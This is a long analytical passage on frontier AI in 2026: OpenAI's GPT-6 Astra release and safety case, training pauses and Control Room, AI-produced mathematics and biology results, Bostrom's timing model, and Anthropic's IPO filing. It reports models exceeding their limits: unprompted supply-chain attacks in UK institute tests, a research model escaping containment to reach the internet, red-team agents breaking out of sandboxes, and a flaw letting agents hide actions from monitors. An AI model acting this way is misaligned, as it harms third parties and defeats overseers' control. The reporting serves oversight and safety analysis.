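This was a much fuller case than OpenAI had made for its 2024 releases. The company named the dangers, reported results that outsiders could compare with their own, and admitted that the safeguards could not replace a well-behaved model. The weakest part was the inference from Astra's perfect record in a few tests to its behaviour in general. On 8 September, in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The next day, OpenAI acknowledged the weakness in a revision of the *GPT-6 Astra System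 Card* (2026), which stated that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also told readers to consider evidence about the model's awareness of being tested and the limits of monitoring.

### The launch and the UK institute's findings

OpenAI began selling Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming its rating and four weeks after first raising the possibility. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow within days. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

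Anthropic's partners had a nine-week head start on the public in the spring. OpenAI planned to give testers Astra's full hacking abilities at launch, so its testers had little or no head start. The difference matters only if someone defeats the safeguards on the public version. Defenders had also been using strong models from Anthropic and OpenAI for months, so another nine weeks would probably have helped them less than the first nine did.

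Later that month the UK AI Security Institute published a finding that fits badly with OpenAI's tests. The institute had tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2 percent of the simulated runs, Astra attacked targets outside its task through software those targets relied on, without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3 percent of runs.

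Astra was the more restrained model in OpenAI's tests but the less restrained one in the institute's. Both results can be true because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. If both models tried equally often, the one better at hacking would succeed more often. That would partly excuse Astra's training, but it would not make the attacks less harmful to their targets.

Customers get Astra only with the classifiers switched on, so the 29.2 percent figure does not describe what they would see. But it does suggest that the release relied more on those outer safeguards than *Path to Astra* implied. OpenAI had hoped that future models would behave well enough never to trigger them. The institute reported on 28 September, 25 days after Astra went on sale.

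### The stop after 20 September

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an internal research model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, which it used to contact an outside chatbot. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* says that monitoring introduced over the summer caught it. But the automatic shutdown mechanism did not work, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports in its headline.

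OpenAI paused training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. In a statement quoted by Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, it said it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Customers could apparently keep using Astra throughout. The table compares this pause with the earlier ones.

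| What OpenAI stopped | Began | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of the long-horizon model | Spring or early summer | Several weeks before 20 July | Not disclosed |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | After 20 July | By 18 August | Two weeks |
| Astra work without the stricter controls | 7 August | In stages | Varied |
| The largest reinforcement-learning run | Between 20 July and 18 August | 28 August | 10 to 39 days |
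| Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 20 September | 1 October | 11 days |

OpenAI imposed the broad 11-day stop in September after a much smaller incident than the one in July. It used the time to fix weaknesses and have teams of its own agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired these flaws and concluded that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This conclusion does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that the monitors would detect.

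A pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found more weaknesses, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

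Safety was therefore not settled on either 28 August or 1 October. The September escape shows that the August standard for restarting was too low in at least one respect. Perhaps no standard would have caught every configuration error, and OpenAI's monitor did catch this one in use, but a company that relies on catching escapes also needs a working way to stop them.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the new training rules

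While the stop was still in force, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next model it had planned to sell, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for that same quality four weeks earlier. Further training may have weakened it, or the newer tests may have been harder. OpenAI stopped a planned product because of a test result about misbehaviour that involved no malicious user. In the cases from 2024 and 2025, doubts about a model's behaviour had not delayed a launch.

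OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but did sell GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model. Anthropic had likewise kept releasing Opus models while it withheld Mythos Preview. A developer with several models can hold back the most dangerous one and still have something new to offer, so OpenAI gave up less by shelving Astra than a company with a single product would have. Shelving a release also does not by itself end internal use, and OpenAI resumed internal use of its frontier models three days after the Journal's report.

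On the same day as that report, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity's risk is acceptable. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings unforeseen behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines covered only reinforcement learning and left out internal and external deployment.

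The practice became stricter over the next seven weeks. By 10 November, according to The Insider, every research task in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case. OpenAI had also built a central system called Control Room. Before producing output, a model's software requests permission from Control Room, which denies it if staff or a monitor have stopped the task. If Control Room breaks down, frontier models in research also stop.

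Control Room can halt a model within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Under the August procedure, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and responders then had another 30 minutes to decide whether it was a false alarm. Automatic stopping removes most of that hour, but it doesn't shorten the time before a monitor detects a problem, which in July was more than a week.

On 18 November, OpenAI set out its approach to risk in research, internal deployment and external deployment in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, lists four layers of protection: alignment, isolation, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring and response. OpenAI said that, given the current state of safety research, it should train frontier models without any connection to the live internet. It also admitted that even several barriers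 might not contain a more capable model.

These rules close much of the gap that the July breach exposed, because they protect research models whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. But OpenAI sets the rules itself and can loosen them, as it did with its persuasion policy in 2025. How reliable an approved safety case is also depends on how independent its approver is.

### Revenue, rivals and motive

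OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release Astra soon. Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) called the model OpenAI's competitor to Anthropic's Fable and noted that it cost the same as Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day *Path to Astra* came out, according to 9to5Mac. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) judged that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases and was trying to recover from the embarrassment over Hugging Face. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) also described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative.

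The reported revenue figures are uncertain, but they show how much was at stake. On 13 August The Business Times put OpenAI's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at over $40 billion. On 29 September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about it. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

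If both figures are right, OpenAI's annualized revenue grew by as much as $30 billion in less than seven weeks. Astra had been on sale for under four of those weeks, and nobody outside the company knows how much of the increase came from it. If all of it did, Astra was bringing in nearly $600 million a week by the end of September. The true amount must be lower, but even a fraction of that would make a few more weeks of testing look expensive. Fortune reported that the pauses had already delayed the launch.

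The dates of the Astra decisions fit both a rushed release and OpenAI's own explanation. Within a week, OpenAI restarted its largest run, confirmed that Astra was dangerous enough to be rated Critical, and began selling it. If the company had been building safeguards since early August and finished them at the end of the month, it would have taken the same steps in the same order. The GPT-4o case was easier to judge because insiders said that the safety teams had asked for more time and that the date could not move. Evidence of that kind could show what drove the Astra decision.

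OpenAI's decisions to pause some training and give up a release are better evidence of its motives, because a company that cared only about keeping up would probably have done less. The two-week pause and the September stop differed in scope, but together they meant that OpenAI was not running reinforcement learning on at least some of its best models for 25 of the 73 days from 20 July to 1 October. It also gave up a flagship release in October, even though Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, as Reuters reported, and Google had announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to 9to5Google.

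OpenAI made this point itself on 1 December, in a call for common limits on the most capable models. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that the company said it had paused in September despite the competitive disadvantage. The claim is credible, but after the Hugging Face breach, another public one could have driven customers away, so caution and commercial interest partly coincided. OpenAI also paused when Astra was newly on sale, so it could earn money from the model while its research stood still.

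In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports this alongside OpenAI's new agreements with outside evaluators. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI's own account partly supports them for July, because the company resumed tests without understanding what its agents had done, but they fit September less well.

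Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic feared that executives could put commercial interests first, according to Business Today's summary of an Axios report based on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at the two companies. Some thought their companies should stop training new models altogether. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the new safety requirements could slow future releases. Outsiders will be able to check part of that response, because METR is to assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. The other three evaluators will also study models, training and safeguards, but none of the four is assigned to examine how OpenAI chooses launch dates.

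## Mathematics and biology done with unreleased models

A developer can show what a model can do without selling it. On 6 October 2026, about a week after news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical papers by a model it had not named or released. Six weeks later, an Anthropic employee announced a proof of the best-known open problem in mathematics.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

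OpenAI had been trying unreleased models on open problems for months. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published around 1 August, presented solutions to ten problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) relays OpenAI's claim that each solution cost less than $2,000 and points out that the company did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. In September OpenAI claimed to have resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and then more than 100 other open problems. It did not name the other problems, and mathematicians complained that they could not check the claim.

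The October release addressed part of that complaint. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related papers. Nearly all of them came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

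The most striking claim is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) are tied to how the prime numbers are spread. Each input has two coordinates. The Riemann hypothesis implies that no zero has a first coordinate above 1/2, and OpenAI's manuscript claims that none has one above 7/8. Earlier proofs had excluded zeros only from a region that narrows as the second coordinate grows. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich says a human who did this would win an instant Fields Medal, the highest honour for mathematicians under 40 (thezvi, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*). He was reacting to the claim and had not checked the proof.

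OpenAI also released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Someone has to check the others by reading the manuscripts. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, all from a group without Lean proofs, over a sign error and revised fourteen more. Nobody could have read the whole collection in a day, so these corrections are weak evidence of how many errors remain.

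By October, outside mathematicians had confirmed few of the results. OpenAI had consulted a panel of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel had not endorsed the findings. Outsiders also could not rerun the work. OpenAI said it was working on a responsible release of the model but gave no date.

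### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his personal website. He said that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, along with a broader version that many other theorems assume. He had worked on it for six weeks, so he must have started around the time OpenAI published its partial result.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes the method. Alpöge started from a related theorem that Sergei Stepanov proved in 1969 for a simpler setting. Stepanov used a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a series of transformations. He credits Claude with calculating how long the series had to be. He admits he is not yet an expert in Claude's part and that his account of it "might make zero sense".

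He released the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean code. A machine-written draft in ordinary mathematical language ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he considered unreadable. A computer can check the whole argument, but people must still confirm that the statement at the top of the code really is the Riemann hypothesis and that the code contains no extra assumptions or unfinished steps.

Outside support came quickly. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the check on his own computer and had seen at least three other mathematicians do the same, according to Eisenstadt and Metz in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that two independent groups announced "full confidence" in the proof the next day. James Maynard of Oxford was "98 or 99 percent certain", as quoted in Engadget's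 *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. The proof has much stronger confirmation than OpenAI's collection had in October. Formal recognition will take longer, because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication in a qualifying outlet before awarding its $1 million prize.

It is less clear who else could have done this. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Alpöge's announcement did not name the version of Claude. He probably used an unreleased one, since Anthropic had three finished but unreleased models in early November, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) had mentioned an unreleased research version of Claude in connection with mathematics in September. If he used a publicly available model, any mathematician with enough money and skill could have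 attempted the same thing.

### The enzyme and the Copenhagen group

Anthropic set up a biology research group in spring 2026 and announced the group's first discovery on 23 September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for closer study. One agent found a string of short repeats beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria, an arrangement resembling CRISPR. Human scientists then did the laboratory experiments.

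Anthropic calls the system ART. Its function is unknown, and other scientists had not yet reviewed the results. Researchers already knew of the enzyme at its centre, a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that Anthropic presented the surrounding system, including the repeats and a second protein, as new.

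Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying these enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of the original New York Times article, reports Mestre's claims that he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same experimental data that Claude later found. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper on the enzymes to Claude, and worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them.

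Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and had not given its biologists access to them. Both accounts could be true, because two groups looking at the same public data may well see the same pattern. Amodei said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable system. But Mestre cannot check what Claude was trained on, so he has to rely on what the company says. He is winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other companies' models.

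Anyone can check Alpöge's proof without knowing how he found it. But only Anthropic has the records needed to determine whether Claude made a discovery "autonomously".

### What the company gets from a discovery

The simplest gain is prestige. On the day of the enzyme announcement, Amodei told the UN Security Council that the enzyme might be a new way to edit genes. Eisenstadt and Metz write that OpenAI and Anthropic have worked for years to show off their best models by solving hard problems in mathematics and the life sciences. A proof impresses people who would never read a benchmark table, and rivals learn less from it than they would from a released model.

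Research with unreleased models is also cheap. If each of OpenAI's 4,000 attempts had cost $2,000, the most it said it spent on any of its ten results in August, the total would be $8 million. At the annual revenue run rate of over $40 billion reported that month, OpenAI would take in that much in less than two hours. Not releasing the model also saves the company the cost of serving customers and building safeguards against their misuse of it.

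These demonstrations can also advertise a later product. OpenAI found its ten August results with what it called "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". About a week after publishing them, it warned that it could not rule out the Critical level of hacking ability in the same model. Customers could buy Astra a month after the results appeared.

Anthropic uses its own drug research in a similar way. R&D World reports that the company presented an in-house programme on neglected diseases as a way to gain experience and credibility with the drug companies it sells Claude Science to. The programme may still help patients the industry neglects. But Anthropic did not say what it would do with a promising drug, and clinical trials are the slow and expensive part of developing one.

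Scientific work probably helps with recruitment too. After graduating from Harvard, Alpöge told an interviewer that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis. A company can offer someone like him early access to the best model, which a university cannot match. The work may also impress investors, but the dates of the Riemann announcement count against the suspicion that Anthropic used the proof to sell shares. Alpöge asked Amodei for permission on the Sunday before Anthropic's shares began trading, wrote that "there was a constraint to respect", and announced the proof the day after the listing. If Anthropic had wanted the proof to help sell shares, it would have wanted it out sooner.

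OpenAI also uses this work to measure its models. They had reached the top of the company's existing mathematics tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so it needed harder questions. Unsolved problems have no known answers that could leak into the training data.

### Access through the company

Scientists outside the companies do benefit. A proof of the broader Riemann hypothesis establishes many theorems that had been proved only on the assumption that the hypothesis is true. OpenAI put the manuscripts under an open-source licence and promised to fund workshops on understanding them. It has also offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models.

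But the internal model is not ChatGPT, and OpenAI chooses which problems it is used on. An outside mathematician may spend years on a question that a company settles in an afternoon. OpenAI's advisory panel urged companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and compute, and avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. In October OpenAI disclosed estimates of the compute but not the model's name. International Business Times reports that OpenAI did not publish the prompts either, although thezvi quotes a line from one.

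Commercial rivalry can also affect co-authorship. In September Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on fluid equations on the same day that OpenAI announced a related result. Buckmaster alleged that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Whoever is right, the dispute raises a concern mathematicians did not previously have, about which company a co-author works for.

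### The argument that delay costs lives

The best argument for using powerful models quickly is that people are dying of diseases the models might help to cure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. But he also calls for slower progress, because an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

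In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), who co-developed the race model in *Racing to the Precipice*, tries to work out how long a delay is worth the deaths that occur during it. He compares superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so not operating also leads to deaths.

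He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. Launching raises average life expectancy if the chance of survival multiplied by 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97 percent.

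A developer can also wait, which makes the question more realistic. Take a case with these assumptions:

- Before launch, people die at a rate of 1 in 40 a year (*m₀* = 0.025).
- After a successful launch, the rate is 1 in 1,400 (*m₁* ≈ 0.0007).
- A launch today has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone (*p* = 0.5).
- Safety work cuts that risk by a tenth of its current level each year, a continuous rate of *r* = −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.105.
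- A year of life is worth the same whenever it comes.

Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)], which here gives 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to 19 percent, but 21 percent of the people alive today have died. Waiting that long, rather than launching at once, raises the chance that someone alive today lives to see a successful launch from 50 percent to 64 percent, and raises average remaining life from 700 years to 910.

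If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best wait is only eight months. In the first year, safety work reduces the risk at a rate of about 2.1 percentage points a year, but deaths among people who would have survived the launch offset about 2.0 of those points. Waiting the eight months adds less than one year to an average of 1,120 years, so in the model, launching now is almost as good as launching a little later.

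| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

The more elaborate versions of Bostrom's analysis give less weight to distant years, allow for a better quality of life after launch, and assume that safety progress speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. In these versions, the best choice is often to reach that system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. In Cotra's scenario, Magma would reach that point when it finished training Alex. A leading developer could use some of its lead for such a pause, but Bostrom notes that today's leads are only a few months. He also says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

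### Objections to the calculation

The calculation counts only people who are alive now. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, and the world waits 30 years. More than half of today's population would die during the wait, and average remaining life would fall from 1,120 years to about 677, but the risk of extinction would drop to under 1 percent. Anyone who cares a great deal about future generations would choose to wait.

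In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he set aside the analysis that includes future people, and advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, but replied that people also want their parents to live, which favours an earlier launch.

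*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* defends the focus on the present. It objects to treating AI as a special case in which the risk of extinction outweighs everything else, and would judge AI with the tools we use for housing policy or medicine. This position is reasonable when the risk is small, but a 20 percent risk of extinction gives people alive today plenty to fear for themselves. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström writes at 58 that he worries AI will kill him before he turns 65, and he finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

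Even among people alive today, an average hides differences in how long each person should want to wait. With a 50 percent starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with ten years left to live and almost thirteen years for someone with sixty. The model also treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certainty that 97 percent of people die while the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would refuse the second option, and it is hard to see why a company should be free to accept the first for them.

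The answer also depends heavily on how fast delay reduces the risk, as the table shows, and nobody has measured that. Waiting is pointless if progress is very slow, and it needn't be long if progress is very fast. If Amodei is right that a year or two would greatly reduce the danger, the figures near the bottom of the table apply, and Bostrom's own formula gives a wait of two and a half to four years.

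Narrower tools could also change how long it is best to wait. If ordinary medicine, helped by weaker AI, doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the best wait in the 20 percent case would rise from eight months to 6.6 years. Bostrom accepts the principle but doubts that near-superintelligent systems would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments need long trials. Still, some of the benefit does not require the most dangerous model. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Mythos Preview and the publicly available Opus 4.8 both achieved hit rates above 20 percent across 15 protein targets with little human help.

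Developers should therefore be careful about using this argument to justify an ordinary release. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning caused deaths only to the extent that it delayed a cure, and a drug that spends years in trials will rarely arrive two weeks later because one training run was paused. The pause therefore did not cause 2.4 million deaths, though about that many people die in two weeks. The results from these models so far would not have saved many people either, because the Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical use and nobody yet knows what ART does.

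### Whether science is the safer use

Pure mathematics looks like the safest way for a company to use a powerful model. Only a few employees need access, so criminals cannot sign up as customers and misuse it. The model can run on a computer with no internet connection, and the proof checker Lean can catch a false proof however persuasive it sounds.

OpenAI did not always get that safety in practice. The long-horizon model that disproved a conjecture in geometry also broke out of its sandbox during a different task to post on GitHub. What a model can access matters more than the subject it is working on, because it has the same abilities in both cases.

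Other sciences carry their own risks. Willison notes that researchers spent $100,000 on Mythos Preview tokens and found cryptographic weaknesses, which are as useful to thieves as to the people who repair them. Skill in designing proteins overlaps with the biological knowledge that led Anthropic to restrict Fable 5. Anthropic's laboratory does not handle pathogens that can infect humans. People carry out all its experiments, but that may change. Amodei has not ruled out letting Claude operate the equipment, and The Insider reports that Anthropic is studying whether AI can run laboratory robots with little human involvement.

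One advantage of using a model for science rather than to build its successor is that a theorem about prime numbers does not make the next model more capable. But the two uses are not fully separate. OpenAI's collection includes a faster method of matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computing in AI. The method is not yet practical, but a usable version would make every model cheaper to train. OpenAI also runs these problems as tests during development, so the scientific work helps the company see how its training is going.

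Selling a model exposes it to far more people, but it also makes the developer prepare for them. Anthropic built classifiers before it sold Fable 5, and OpenAI's products had controls that its research models lacked until the Hugging Face breach. A model used only by mathematicians and biologists inside the company has no customers to complain and, by default, no outside testers. It is therefore safer than a product only if the developer guards it at least as well.

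## Revenue, computing contracts and shareholders in Anthropic's stock-market filing

Before a company can sell shares to the public in the United States, it must file a Form S-1 with the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. The filing is the fullest public record of the commercial pressure on a frontier developer. Investors can sue over false statements in it, which makes it more reliable than most of what developers publish about themselves. The threat of lawsuits also leads lawyers to list even unlikely risks, so a warning in the filing doesn't show that Anthropic considers the danger likely.

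Anthropic and its seven co-founders then sold 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and about $79.4 billion of that went to the company. The shares opened on 19 November at $111.50, which valued Anthropic at around $2 trillion, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).

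### Revenue and an $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, but it reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for that half-year. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes that $72.4 billion of the loss was a change in "fair value", mostly of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

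Suppose a lender gives a company $100 for a note that it can later exchange for ten shares, now worth $10 each. If the shares rise to $30 each, the note is worth $300, and the company records a $200 loss even though it has paid out no cash. Existing shareholders bear the cost, because the lender can get $300 of shares for $100. Anthropic doesn't have to cover its loss in cash, and the loss is large because investors came to think the company was worth far more. According to thezvi, Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year.

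The operating result, which leaves out these revaluations, is a better guide to how the business is doing.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure costs | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Net loss | $66.3 billion | $23.3 billion |

In its November filing, Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations and $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term contracts, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The short-term compute cost "significantly more" than compute bought years ahead. Anthropic was willing to pay this premium, and go from profit to loss, to have more chips immediately.

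Revenue growth also slowed, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Opus models and partly to Fable's 30-day data retention, which is a safeguard against misuse.

### Most of the compute goes to research

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of this, about two thirds, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Serving paying customers took 27 percent at most. The research share includes scientific work such as the enzyme search, but most of it presumably went into better models.

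Customers therefore pay to develop the next model. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after also subtracting marketing and fees to partners such as cloud companies that resell Claude.

A pause in training would cost Anthropic less in the short run than one might expect, because the freed chips could serve customers it currently turns away. The company writes that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". In the first half of the year, each dollar spent on serving customers brought in nearly seven dollars of revenue. At that rate, moving a tenth of the research compute to customers would have added about $4 billion in revenue. This would work only while people still wanted the existing models, so the financial case against pausing training depends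 mostly on what rivals would release in the meantime. Holding back a finished model, by contrast, would lose the company sales immediately.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

A compute commitment is a contract to pay for computing capacity for years, often whether or not the buyer uses it. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by mid-2026. The terms in the table are those Tom's Hardware compiled from the first filing, and the amended figures for the cloud companies come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

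| Supplier | Amount | Term | Owed regardless of use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, starting from 2026 | Yes, except on default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Yes |
| Google and others (more Google-designed chips) | $125–150 billion, estimated | Delivery 2028 to 2031 | Depends on delivery and other conditions |
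| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Only until Anthropic can give 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Yes |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Yes, for capacity that Microsoft delivers |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only for capacity delivered and accepted |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly; $34.9 billion lapses if Lambda can't secure its building |
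| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | From 2027 | No fixed sum, but few rights to cancel |

Even if a supplier breaks its contract, Anthropic must usually give it a chance to fix the breach before ending the contract. If Anthropic buys less than the minimum from Google or Amazon, it pays the difference.

Anthropic's commitments of all kinds totalled $895.4 billion in the November filing and $900.9 billion in the amendment of 10 November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion either depends on conditions, such as a supplier obtaining finance, or can be cancelled. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that about $69.8 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030.

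Anthropic buys much of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If it orders too little, it has to turn customers away or pay short-term prices. If it orders too much, it still has to pay for the extra chips, and releasing a popular new model is an obvious way to use them.

### One supplier and the cost of a delay

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The capacity comes from SpaceXAI, a SpaceX subsidiary that also develops the rival Grok models. After several amendments, the payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Payments to this one supplier would then equal about 55 percent of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter, which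 was $5.65 billion. The share will probably be lower by December because revenue will probably have grown.

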